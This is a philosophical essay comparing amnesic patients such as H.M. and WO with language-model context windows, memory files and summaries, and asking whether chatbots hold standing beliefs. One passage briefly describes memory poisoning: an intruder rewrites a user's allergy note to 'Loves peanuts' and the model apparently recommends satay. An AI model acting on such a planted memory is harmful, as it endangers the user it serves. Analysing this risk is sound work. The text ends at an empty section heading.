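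Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (memory of events in one's own life) from semantic memory (knowledge of facts and word meanings). Researchers have long agreed that new episodic memories depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobes. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that semantic memory depends on it too, but others have disputed that claim.

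### Beliefs that last for seconds

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to relieve his epilepsy. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., was 27. He could still hold a conversation, name objects and talk about things he had learned long before the operation, but he forgot new experiences almost at once. The psychologist Brenda Milner described how he once remembered the number 584 for about fifteen minutes by constantly working through how its digits were related. He explained that they add up to 17, and that taking away the 8 leaves 9, which splits into 5 and 4. A minute or so after his attention shifted, he had forgotten the number and didn't know anyone had given him one.

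H.M. retained the number for fifteen minutes, much longer than the traveller held her belief about gate 14. But he had to keep it in mind the whole time, like the passenger who mutters "fourteen" all the way across the terminal, so he had no standing belief about which number it was.

Some of H.M.'s other beliefs may have barely qualified as standing beliefs. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of close relationships in three amnesic patients, notes that people with this condition can usually manage a simple conversation as long as nothing distracts them. If a visitor told H.M. that she was a nurse, and two sentences later he asked which hospital she worked at, he had kept that belief while thinking about something else.

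The musicologist and conductor Clive Wearing retained new experiences for even less time. A viral infection in 1985 destroyed his ability to remember episodes from his life but left most of his general knowledge intact, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*. He could still play the piano. The speaker in a film transcript from the educational publisher Macmillan estimates that Wearing could remember the last ten or twenty seconds, or perhaps half a minute if nothing distracted him.

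Wearing repeatedly wrote in his diary that he was now awake, often as if for the first time. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people in Toulouse who reported similar experiences after inflammation of the hippocampus. One of them, who forgot things within seconds or minutes, felt as if they had just woken from a three-minute nap. Two of the three found the feeling strange, but the third, like Wearing, didn't seem to question it.

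Wearing's years of writing these entries don't show that he had a standing belief for years. "I have just woken up" is true only for a short time after waking, so in each entry he made a new claim about a new moment. Throughout those years, he remained ready to draw this conclusion whenever he noticed that he could remember nothing before the present, which Audi would call a disposition to believe.

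People with transient global amnesia suddenly stop retaining new information but usually recover within a day, some within a few hours. *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with a Unilateral Infarction of the Fornix* describes a 60-year-old woman who had spent the day doing chores with her brother and could remember nothing of it beyond breakfast. She kept asking him the date and what they had done that day, even though she had just heard the answers.

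Suppose he told her it was the fourth. If she could look in her bag for her keys and still know the date, she had a standing belief for those few seconds. She had only made a judgement if she forgot the date as soon as her attention moved. Her repeated questions suggest that she rarely retained an answer for long after making the judgement.

### Ninety minutes at a time

The patient whose memory most resembles a context window is a British serviceman whom researchers call WO. He had root-canal treatment under local anaesthetic on 14 March 2005, while stationed in Germany. According to The Independent's *Real-life Groundhog Day*, he remembers everything up to 1.40 that afternoon but retains anything later for only ninety minutes.

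*Profound anterograde amnesia following routine anaesthetic and dental procedure* (Burgess and Chadalavada, 2015) compares WO with four other patients from the medical literature. All five learned new material, then forgot it completely within hours or days. Their intellect was unaffected, and they could retain more than working memory allows, meaning more than a person can keep in mind at once. WO had no structural brain damage, and the doctors found no psychological explanation for his amnesia.

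Suppose that at ten in the morning his wife tells him that a plumber is coming at eleven to mend the boiler. He reads the newspaper and argues with her about a crossword clue. At five to eleven he moves the car to make room for a van, and when the bell rings he lets in a stranger with a bag of tools. Had the plumber rung at half past ten to postpone, WO would have left the car where it was. By three o'clock he has no idea who mended the boiler. (The plumber is invented, but WO's behaviour here is what the doctors' account would lead us to expect.)

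For most of that morning, WO had a standing belief that a plumber was due at eleven. The belief persisted while he did the crossword. It combined with what he knew about vans and driveways and got him out of his chair, and a phone call would have changed it. A man with a normal memory would have acted the same way for the same reasons.

WO's case is stronger in one respect than that of the traveller who died a minute after reading the departures board. Someone who thinks that beliefs must be able to last could accept the traveller's belief about the gate, because it would have lasted for hours if she had lived. WO's belief about the plumber would have ended by the afternoon however long he lived, because of how his memory works. A model's belief about a peanut allergy also ends because of how the model works, so WO is the better comparison.

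Many ordinary beliefs last no more than ninety minutes, so the capacity's short duration doesn't rule out belief. A guest at a party knows which windowsill her glass is on, and forgets once she has finished the drink. We would still say she knew where it was, even if we learned that a brain condition would have made her forget anyway.

Other patients lose new information more slowly. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a young woman who, for more than fifteen years after a whiplash injury, retained new information for one to four hours. *Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting Can Become Apparent Within 3–8 Hours of Wakefulness* reports an experiment with eleven people who had transient epileptic amnesia, a form of epilepsy that disrupts memory. They and sixteen healthy volunteers learned word lists one morning, and the researchers tested them after half an hour, three hours,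 eight hours, a day and a week. The patients' unusual forgetting became apparent between three and eight hours after they learned the words, and they showed no further loss over the first night.

Patients with this disorder typically do as well as anyone when tested on a list of words after half an hour. If a belief had to last for a day, a patient who said then that "violin" was on the list wouldn't believe it, but a volunteer without the disorder who gave the same answer would.

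### The same morning again

When WO wakes up, he believes that it is 14 March 2005, that he is still in the forces abroad, and that he has a dental appointment. His wife gets him to read a list of important facts that his family keeps up to date, which corrects his beliefs for a while. Gerald Burgess, the psychologist who examined him, told The Independent that some events since 2005 still surprise WO.

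This surprise is good evidence that a belief is gone rather than merely out of use. A man who has known for years that his daughter is grown up isn't surprised when someone mentions it, even if he wasn't thinking about it. For ninety minutes after reading the list, WO presumably isn't surprised either. In Schwitzgebel's terms, he has both the emotional dispositions that go with the belief and the disposition to say the right thing, and then he loses them.

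WO's old belief about the date is hard to dislodge. Each day's evidence overrides it only until the next morning. What a model learns in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is hard to dislodge in the same way, and that seemed a serious departure from the role of belief. But WO's belief departs from the role in the same way, and nobody would deny that he really believes he has to go to the dentist.

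Nobody knows why WO forgets. In Neuroscience News' *Amazing Case of Man With 90 Minute Memory*, Burgess speculates that WO's brain may lack proteins it needs to make new memories permanent, because WO forgets at about the time when brains normally use them. Burgess stresses that this is a guess, and says there is too little evidence to blame the anaesthetic or the dentist.

*Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* discusses patients whose memory loss has no clear physical cause, including some who remember their past well but can't retain anything new. A patient of this kind might still have the new memories somewhere in his brain but be unable to reach them. WO's doctors found no sign of this, but even if it were true of him, it would be odd to say that at three o'clock he believed the plumber had come, since he couldn't say so, would act as though nobody had come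 and would be surprised to hear otherwise. Likewise, a model no longer believes the content of a message that has dropped out of its context window, even though the message may still be on the company's server.

### What patients learn without remembering it

H.M. learned a few things after 1953, but he struggled with new words. In one experiment, which Duff and colleagues recount, he studied eight rare words and their meanings, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed an average of 7.3 rounds to learn all eight. H.M. hadn't learned any after 20 rounds, so the researchers stopped. They estimated that he would have needed 335.

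In *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004) tested him on people who had become famous since his operation, whose names he might have picked up from television and magazines. He saw pairs of names, one famous and one not, and picked the famous one more often than chance would predict. For about a third of those he recognized, he could add a correct fact, such as that the astronaut John Glenn had something to do with rockets. Duff and colleagues point out that he knew far fewer of these people than healthy volunteers did, and that his knowledge of them was sparse and inconsistent.

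If H.M. had this information about Glenn for years and could produce it when asked, it was a standing belief by any measure. He couldn't remember hearing of Glenn, but most of us believe that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when we first heard it. Patients with his condition can therefore have two kinds of new standing beliefs: brief ones picked up in a conversation, and a few long-lasting ones absorbed slowly through repetition.

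Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., is another example. A motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30, left him without any episodic memories, even from before the accident. He knew that his family owned a cottage but couldn't recall a single visit to it. He also soon forgot new experiences. But with a lot of repetition, he learned to complete a number of new sentences, and he could still complete many of them a year later.

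It is less clear that he believed what they said. In a later experiment, Hamann and Squire asked amnesic patients to learn 40 three-word sentences, such as "MEDICINE cured HICCUP", and then to fill in the last word. The patients improved from 0% to 19% correct, while the volunteers got more than 75%. Someone who says "hiccup" on seeing the first two words may have learned only which word comes next. Duff and colleagues report that what amnesic patients learn this way is often rigid unless the training presents the material in varied ways.

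A model fine-tuned on a few wordings of a sentence, like the supermarket's assistant, also learns slowly from repetition, and what it learns lasts but has few connections to anything else. WO's belief about the plumber was much better connected, but it was gone by the afternoon.

Feelings can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained Experience of Emotion After Loss of Memory in Patients with Amnesia*, showed sad film clips to five patients with damage to the hippocampus, and happy clips on another occasion. The patients took a memory test within about ten minutes. Healthy viewers typically recalled around thirty details of the clips, but one patient recalled none. The patients still reported more sadness or happiness than before the films, well after they had forgotten most of what they had seen.

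This shows that a film can go on affecting someone after she has forgotten it, but her sadness isn't a belief about the film. She can't tell from the sadness whose funeral she watched, or even that she watched one.

Some feelings that outlast a memory have an object. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes an experiment by Édouard Claparède, a Swiss psychologist of the early twentieth century. He shook hands with an amnesic patient while hiding a pin between his fingers. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand, though she had no specific memory of the pin.

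Tranel and Damasio (1993) studied the same effect more carefully in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence Does Not Require Structures in Hippocampal System or Amygdala*. Their patient, Boswell, had severe damage to both temporal lobes and recognized nobody he had met since his illness. Over five days, one member of staff treated him kindly, a second was neutral and a third made him do tedious tasks. Tranel and Damasio then showed him sets of four photographs, each including one of these people, and asked whom he would go to for help. He picked the kind one more than 80% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. He picked the neutral one at about the chance rate and the unpleasant one hardly ever.

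Whether Boswell believed that this man was kind seems to be what Schwitzgebel calls an "in-between" case. His preference for the man lasted, even while he did other things, and it guided his choices in the right direction. But he didn't recognize the man's face and couldn't give a reason for his choice. If someone had told him that the man in the photograph was a convicted thief, he would have had nothing to weigh against the claim. He also probably could not have concluded that the man would be good company on a trip.

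A later experiment produced something more like a belief. In *Development of Shared Information in Communication Despite Hippocampal Amnesia*, Duff and colleagues (2006) had four amnesic patients play a matching game with someone they knew well. The two sat on either side of a low barrier, each with the same twelve abstract shapes, and the patient described the shapes so that the partner could put them in the same order. They did this 24 times over two days. At first the patients described each shape at length, saying for example that it looked like a man having a siesta. With practice the pairs settled on short labels such as "siesta man", and the patients became quicker at about the same rate as healthy people.

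These patients had learned a name for each shape and could use it again after other activities. A name for a particular thing is more specific than Boswell's liking, and their partners could have corrected it. It might still have been only a habit of saying certain words on seeing certain shapes. A good test would be to ask a patient to pick out the siesta man from a new set of drawings, or to draw him from memory.

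*Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, emphasizes that the ability to learn from emotional experiences is crucial to forming and keeping relationships. A model has no equivalent ability between conversations. If a user is rude to it for an hour, no aversion to her remains in its weights, and it will treat her like anyone else when she starts a new conversation.

WO resembles a model more closely than H.M. or Boswell does on this point. According to Burgess and Chadalavada, patients like WO also completely forget implicit material, meaning things people can learn without remembering that they learned them. H.M. got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he thought he was doing it for the first time. Burgess says WO can't keep new skills of this sort.

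### Stuck in time?

In *Individuals with Episodic Amnesia Are Not Stuck in Time*, the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues (2014) dispute a common description of patients with profound amnesia. People often call these patients stuck in time because they can't recall their recent past and may be unable to picture their future. The paper's main evidence comes from the patient K.C., who understood that time passes, could place himself in relation to his past and future, and had normal attitudes to both. He knew there would be a next summer, though he couldn't imagine what he would be doing then.

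K.C. could also take the future into account when making decisions. In an earlier experiment by Donna Kwan, Craver and others, he chose between smaller amounts of money at once and larger amounts later. The longer the delay, the less he valued the larger amount, in much the same orderly way as healthy people. If he had lived only in the present, he would have had no reason to prefer any delayed sum. Servais and colleagues also cite Craver's finding that K.C. could reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions, even though he couldn't imagine particular events in his future.

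No one tested K.C.'s choices about future money by paying him a year later to see whether he still wanted it, and a person could learn to treat such choices as arithmetic. But his answers fit the rest of his life, which included stable tastes, family ties and ordinary concerns. Craver's argument is more persuasive when it relies on these than when it relies on any single experiment. Saying that K.C. was stuck in time confuses what he could remember or imagine with what he knew and cared about.

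The distinction matters for desire. WO's wife can rely on him to want his children to be happy tomorrow, because he already wanted that before his appointment and his amnesia doesn't affect it. His new wants don't last as long. At ten past ten he wants the driveway clear for the plumber, and by three o'clock he no longer wants this, but he still has a longer-lasting wish to keep his house in order. If someone tells him tomorrow that a roofer is coming, he will want the driveway clear again.

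The woman who kept asking her brother the date had a similar pair of desires. Each answer satisfied her wish to know the date, and the wish came back when she forgot the answer. Her concern to find out what was going on persisted throughout. It seems more accurate to say that this lasting concern had produced the same brief desire twenty times by her twentieth question than that a single desire to know the date had lasted all afternoon.

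In the 1930s, another amnesic patient married his fiancée. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* reports that he continued to introduce her as his fiancée and was always as happy to see her as if he had just fallen in love. He kept forgetting the wedding and so was wrong about whether they were married, but his affection for her was a standing state from before the amnesia, and it persisted.

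The pump company's agent may have lasting desires too, if its trained preferences for some tasks over others count as desires. But people dispute whether any one subject has them from one conversation to the next, whereas nobody doubts that WO, who wants his driveway clear today, is the same person who wanted to get his tooth fixed in 2005. A person with amnesia also has hunger, aches, a home and a family that keep giving him the same concerns, while a model in a new conversation has only what its training and the company's instructions supply.

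### Time and tokens

These cases suggest the following comparison with a chatbot that has no other memory than its current conversation.

| | H.M. | WO | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from before | Most knowledge and many older memories | Everything up to 14 March 2005 | Everything in the weights |
| How long new information lasts | While he attends to it, or a little longer | About ninety minutes | While the text stays in the conversation and the context window |
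| What usually ends it | Distraction | The passage of time | The end of the conversation, or too much further text |
| Learning without recollection | Some skills and a few facts | Apparently none | None, while the weights stay fixed |
| Can the old state come back? | No | Apparently not | Yes, if someone reopens the conversation |
| Who has the lasting desires? | One living person | One living person | Disputed |

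The limits are of very different kinds. Suppose that people speak at 150 words a minute, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Then each minute of talk comes to

150 ÷ 0.75 = 200 tokens,

and WO's ninety minutes would hold at most 18,000 tokens of conversation. A context window of a million tokens would hold 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days of talk without a pause. But if WO's wife tells him about the plumber and then nobody says another word, he still forgets after about ninety minutes. A model can receive the same message, sit idle for a month and lose nothing. On the other hand, a user could paste in several long books a second after mentioning her allergy, and push her remark out of the window at once.

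The effect of distraction on H.M. and Wearing has only a rough counterpart in models. Once distraction made H.M. lose the number 584, no question could recover it. Clutter in a long conversation can make a model overlook a fact, but the fact remains in the text, and a direct question will usually recover it.

WO may also be able to prolong a belief by repeating it. If he told his wife at eleven that the plumber was due any minute, he could presumably remember saying so until half past twelve. Likewise, a model whose context window was about to drop the user's first message could preserve the message's content by repeating it in a reply. In both cases there would be some doubt about whether one belief had lasted longer or a second had replaced it, as there was when another server rebuilt the conversation.

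The biggest difference between a model and the patients is that the model's old state can come back when the user reopens the conversation. Burgess thinks whatever happens in WO's brain destroys the memory permanently. In this respect, closing a conversation is more like the general anaesthetic than like amnesia, because the anaesthetised patient knew afterwards where she had parked.

Where the information is stored in the meantime also matters. At half past ten, something in WO's brain held the fact about the plumber. The peanut allergy is recorded in a transcript, which the sceptic likened to a parking ticket. The man who kept introducing his wife as his fiancée similarly relied on the suit he was wearing to conclude that it must be Sunday.

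WO knows that the plumber is coming without looking at anything, so the sceptic can accept everything said about him and still say that a model is like the man in the suit. But that objection has to be about where the information is stored. The sceptic can no longer object that the model's state doesn't last, because WO's doesn't last either.

### "Anterograde amnesia" in AI research

AI researchers have compared language models with these patients since soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, mentions H.M. and the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and tattoos. It points out that ChatGPT's input and output were limited to a combined 2,048 tokens, which is about ten minutes of speech at the rate above.

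*TransformerFAM* (2024) uses the same film, whose hero it describes as forgetting everything but the last ten minutes. It claims that its design, which feeds a model's activity back into its attention mechanism as a form of working memory, could cure the amnesia of language models. By amnesia it means that the context window is too short. That is much less of a problem with windows of a million tokens, and the comparison with someone like Wearing no longer fits well.

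More recent papers use the term for a different problem. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) takes the analogy from *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025). In this analogy, a model has the knowledge it acquired before the "onset", the end of its main training, and whatever is in its context window now, but it can't turn what is in the context into lasting knowledge. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a LessWrong post, likewise says that no pathway leads from the context to the weights. It observes that a model can learn a new style or notation from a few examples within a conversation. Such a model is much closer to WO, who learns normally and then fails to keep what he has learned, than to H.M., who didn't learn even one of the eight rare words.

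The analogy describes an engineering problem well. It distinguishes taking in information from keeping it permanently, and suggests that better short-term memory won't by itself provide long-term memory. But it applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. NVIDIA has described research on test-time training, in which a model compresses the text it is reading into its weights. If the company running such a model kept the changed weights after the conversation, the model would have formed a lasting memory.

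The analogy does less to show that models have beliefs. *Nested Learning* adopts a definition from neuropsychology that counts any change an input causes in a neural system as a memory. By that definition, the sadness left over from a forgotten film is a memory, but it isn't a belief. Lasting for ninety minutes doesn't make a state a belief either, since a kitchen timer can stay in a state that long without believing anything. We count WO's expectation of the plumber as a belief because it works together with his other beliefs, his wishes and his perceptions, all of which he already had when the plumber rang. Whether a model has such surrounding states is part of the dispute.

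The patients provide a counterexample to the argument that conversation-bound states can't be standing beliefs because they never reach long-term memory. If standing beliefs had to reach long-term memory, WO would have acquired hardly any since March 2005, and his wife would be wrong to say that he knew about the plumber.

The word "amnesia" also implies that the same subject remains after the loss, as WO does after forgetting the plumber. If each conversation has its own believer, as on Chalmers's thread view, the word doesn't fit, because the believer in the next conversation never knew about the peanut allergy.

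## An assistant that keeps notes between conversations

Every morning WO reads the list of facts his family keeps for him, and for about ninety minutes he knows what is on it. Many chatbots now start conversations in a similar way. Suppose the user with the peanut allergy opens a new conversation a month after the first and asks for a noodle recipe without mentioning her allergy. The assistant leaves out the peanuts because software saved the line "Allergic to peanuts" in a memory file after the first conversation and put it into the context window before the model began its answer, all without changing the model's weights.

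A friend who did this would have believed all month that she was allergic. The assistant may have believed it all month too, or it may have learned about the allergy again when it read the note.

### Writing the note and loading it

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a model that selects what to record and writes tool calls to create, change or delete files. The developer's software carries out these calls, and the developer controls whether the files still exist when the next conversation starts. At that point, the system prompt instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The software returns a list of file names, and the model opens the ones that seem relevant.

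According to the guide, Claude usually refuses to write down sensitive information, which might include a medical condition such as the user's allergy. Anthropic also advises developers to delete files that the model hasn't opened for a long time, so someone who asks for recipes only at Christmas could lose her allergy note. People, however, have standing beliefs about many things that come up only once a year.

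According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember". Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled memories from users' past chats. The latest version updates these memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Most people update beliefs about their plans in this way without much effort, but every morning WO again believes that the date is 14 March 2005.

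When the software loads a note also matters. ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant details only when they are likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends explicitly saving anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind as a memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the notes it has written at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

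In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) imagines a user who mentions a food allergy in her first session and asks about meals in her fifth. He claims that current systems fail her because they may store the allergy without retrieving it. The example is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues found the same gap between storing a fact and using it unprompted. The gap was much smaller when the fact was already in the context window, so a note that the software always loads should work much better than one the model has to search for unprompted.

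### Otto and Inga

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) contains the best-known argument that a note can be a belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he too believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

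Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They say it takes "one step too many". We would have to mention the notebook in explaining nearly everything Otto does, which would be as pointless as explaining everything Inga does by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote the museum's address in his notebook as 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although their brains are alike. Such cases are ordinary with chatbots. If one user's file lists a peanut allergy and another's lists a prawn allergy, the same model will leave peanuts out of the first user's dinners and prawns out of the second's.

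The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this the more contentious part of the argument. The other part concerns only tools for thinking, such as a calculator that someone always carries. Clark and Chalmers themselves don't claim that anything written down is a belief. They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- Constancy. When the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
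- Easy access. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement. He accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They call the fourth arguable, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or from having their memory tampered with. The others are matters of degree, so if a man sometimes answers "I don't know" without opening his diary, the case that he believes what is in it is weaker.

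### The transcript, the file and the summary

Besides the transcript and the memory file, an assistant may have a third store, a summary of the older part of the conversation. When a conversation gets too long, the model writes this summary and the software drops the messages it covers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer can request this at any time or set a length at which it happens automatically. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Compaction*, gave the default length as 150,000 tokens. If forty messages come to ten or twenty thousand tokens, a conversation would reach that length after 300 to 600 messages.

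The table applies the four conditions to all three stores, leaving out the requirement that the past endorsement was conscious.

| Condition | Transcript | Memory file | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Yes, within its conversation | Yes if always loaded, otherwise only when the model looks | Yes, for the rest of the conversation |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, once loaded | Yes |
| Automatic endorsement | For some sentences | Usually | Usually |
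| Past endorsement | For some sentences | Usually, if the model wrote it | Usually |

The transcript does worst on endorsement because it also contains claims that the model rejected. Suppose the user wrote in the first conversation that her brother thinks a spoonful of peanut oil a day would cure her, and the model replied that it wouldn't and that she shouldn't try it. The transcript contains both claims, so if every sentence in it were one of the model's beliefs, the model would believe both that the oil would cure her and that it wouldn't.

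This doesn't stop a transcript from grounding beliefs. Otto could paste a newspaper cutting into his notebook and write "nonsense" beside it. He wouldn't believe the cutting, but he would still believe that the museum was on 53rd Street. The conditions have to apply to each entry, read in context. This matters less for a memory file the model wrote itself, because the model has usually left out what it rejected.

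ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes the chat in which she mentioned her peanut allergy doesn't necessarily delete the note about it. A person can likewise keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. But if the user is later retested and the software adds "Can eat peanuts" without removing the old note, the file contradicts itself. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. An assistant that did the same with these two notes would not automatically endorse either, and it would be wrong to say that it believed either.

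### "No peanuts"

A summary can omit the peanut allergy. By default, Anthropic instructs the model to write down anything that would help it continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." If the task is writing a cover letter, it isn't obvious that noting the allergy would help.

An omission is less noticeable when the summary keeps a conclusion and drops the reason for it. Suppose the user wrote that she is allergic to peanuts, that even traces give her hives, and that almonds are fine. The summary reduces this to "No peanuts in recipes". For most recipes, the assistant would make the same suggestions from either version, but in other cases its answers would differ.

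| What comes up later | With her original remark | With "No peanuts in recipes" |
|---|---|---|
| A label warns of traces of peanut | Advises against the product | May let it through |
| Her flatmate has just fried satay in the wok | Tells her to wash it first | Has no particular reason to mention it |
| She asks for a biscuit with almonds | Suggests one | May avoid all nuts to be safe |
| She gets hives after eating at a friend's house | Asks what was in the food | May suggest a new soap |
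| She is cooking for her brother, who loves satay | Warns her about handling the sauce | Either leaves out the peanuts or assumes the rule doesn't apply |

A capable model would recover some of this by guessing that a person who wants no peanuts is probably allergic. But she might instead dislike them, or be packing lunch for a child whose school bans them, and the model has less reason to interrupt her about the wok if it is only guessing that she is allergic.

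The summary has turned a belief about the user into something more like one of Bratman's accepted premises. The assistant follows the rule when it plans but has little idea what the rule is for, so it can't extend it to new situations or tell when to drop it. Anthropic suggests that developers write their own instructions when the default summary omits something needed for a later message. That works if the developer can predict what the later messages will be about, which would be hard in the case of the wok.

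### Objections to Otto

One objection is that someone could steal Otto's notebook, and that he can't use it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers answer that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's memory too, and that she keeps her beliefs while asleep or drunk. They ask whether the information is available in most of the situations where it would be useful. By this standard, any belief ChatGPT has about the user's allergy survives when she starts an unpersonalized temporary chat, in which it doesn't use its notes. It would be a more serious problem if an assistant often failed to retrieve a note about the allergy when she asked about food.

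Companies can also change the whole memory system. When Anthropic moved Claude's users to a new kind of memory in 2026, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gave instructions for exporting the old version to users who thought Claude had forgotten something. Most people face less risk of losing their own memories this way, but the risk of losing a belief later doesn't show that the assistant lacks it now.

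Clark and Chalmers argue that a slow connection between Otto and his notebook makes no difference either. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose memory is only weakly linked to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes what she can recall without difficulty. A slow connection is hardly a worry for a chatbot, because once a note is in the context window, the model has the same access to it as to the rest of the text.

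The sceptic objects, as with the patient with the parking ticket, that Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling Otto's reading perception assumes the notebook is outside his mind, which is the point in dispute. They add that the Terminator, the film robot, recalls information by having it appear in his field of view, and that nobody would deny he remembers it.

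The objection is much weaker for a chatbot in one way, because the user's message, the note and a stranger's web page all reach the network as tokens, so we can't sort them into memories and perceptions by how they arrive. But this also strengthens the objection somewhat, because it makes a memory easy to plant. If an intruder changed the file to "Loves peanuts", the model would presumably recommend satay to her. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and leave the question open. He wouldn't if the fourth condition is necessary, but if only the entry's present role matters, both he and the assistant would believe it.

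Some critics say that brain states have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks have meaning only because people use them as signs. That objection applies equally to a memory file and a transcript, so it can't show that the assistant had a belief about the allergy during the first conversation and only a record of it afterwards. Anyone who thinks the belief depends on both the text and the weights can accept that the text means nothing without a reader.

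The strongest objection is that the note's reader may not be its writer. Otto wrote his entries for himself. If each conversation has its own believer, as on Chalmers's thread view, the note passes from one believer to another, like the notes that Birch's doctor leaves for his successor. The new conversation doesn't continue the old thread, because it receives a line about the user and not the old conversation's history. The new believer can't have believed all month that the user has an allergy if it didn't exist until she opened the new conversation.

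Clark and Chalmers say that Otto is best seen as an extended system made up of a living body and its notebook. The parallel claim would be that the believer is the model together with this user's memory file, and that each conversation is one of its activities. Anthropic's products fit this picture to some extent, since *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes one memory that serves both ordinary chats and Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. But Otto had a single body that carried the notebook and had needs and a past of its own, whereas the user's assistant without the file is the same model that everyone else uses.

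### Do people store beliefs?

A sceptic could set Otto aside and offer a simpler account, on which the note causes beliefs but isn't one itself. On this account, the model forms a new belief that the user is allergic each time the software loads the note, and in the month between loadings there is only a file.

The same reasoning may apply to people. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, starts from representationalism, the view that storing a belief means storing an inner representation of its content. Frise argues that human memory rebuilds its contents instead of keeping them, so it doesn't store such representations.

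He describes three stages. When information enters memory, the brain discards most of it, extracts the gist and merges that with what it already holds. Before long-term storage, a second process adds more general content, and runs again every time the person recalls the information. Finally, what she recalls depends partly on the question that prompts the memory and on what else she has been thinking about. For example, people who study a list of words on one theme often remember the theme word itself, although it wasn't on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* also describes this constructive view of memory as the prevailing one, and notes that it doesn't imply that memory is generally inaccurate.

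Frise adds that memory doesn't store a person's acceptance of the claim either. Someone who once imagined beer in her fridge may have stored much the same thing as someone who saw it there. When she recalls it, her brain uses clues such as the amount of detail to judge whether she saw or imagined the beer, and how confident to be. She doesn't believe the beer was there until her brain has made this judgment. Frise concludes that if beliefs are representations, people have beliefs only while those beliefs are active.

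On this view, the friend who left out the peanuts after a month also formed his belief afresh, using information stored in his brain rather than in a file. The sceptic would then be right about the note, but this wouldn't be a difference between the assistant and the friend.

A memory file is closer to a storehouse than the brain is. The words "Allergic to peanuts" come out exactly as they went in, so Frise's first argument doesn't apply to them. Summaries and ChatGPT's background process are more like human memory as he describes it, since they extract the gist and rewrite it. His second argument does apply to the file, because the stored line doesn't determine whether the model will accept it. If the new conversation begins with the user eating a peanut butter sandwich, the model may well doubt the note.

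Frise's first argument seems weaker for plain facts than for memories of events. A process that keeps only the gist of what someone learned can keep the whole belief that a friend is allergic to peanuts, because that belief has no detail beyond its gist. Frise allows that some well-memorized facts may survive unchanged, but thinks it would be odd if people had stored beliefs only in those. That would be odd if there were only a handful of them, but a person knows a great many facts this simple.

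He also doesn't insist on representationalism. If beliefs are sets of dispositions, people can have stored beliefs without stored representations. To avoid counting too many things as beliefs, dispositionalists exclude dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. A train passenger who has just woken with his eyes shut would form many beliefs about the landscape if he opened them, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet. Whether the assistant is like this passenger depends on whether loading the note counts as taking in new information, which is also the question in the dispute about Otto.

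Frise offers a substitute for stored belief, which he calls D-belief, that partly avoids this dispute. A person D-believes a claim if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to believe that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her latest attitude to it was something other than belief. The waking passenger does not meet these conditions, because the landscape would be news to him. Neither does the patient who forgot where she had parked, because on reading her ticket she would know that she had no idea where the car was a moment earlier.

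Frise has people in mind, but we can apply the test to both ways of loading a note. Suppose the file contains the note "She told me in March that she is allergic to peanuts" and the software loads it before every conversation. When the user asks for noodles, the model is disposed to treat the allergy as something it already knew, so it seems to D-believe that she is allergic. If the model instead writes that it doesn't know of any allergies before finding the file, it is in the patient's position. The model that always has the note is therefore more like a person with a memory, even if neither has a stored belief in the strict sense.

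### Keeping the allergy in the weights

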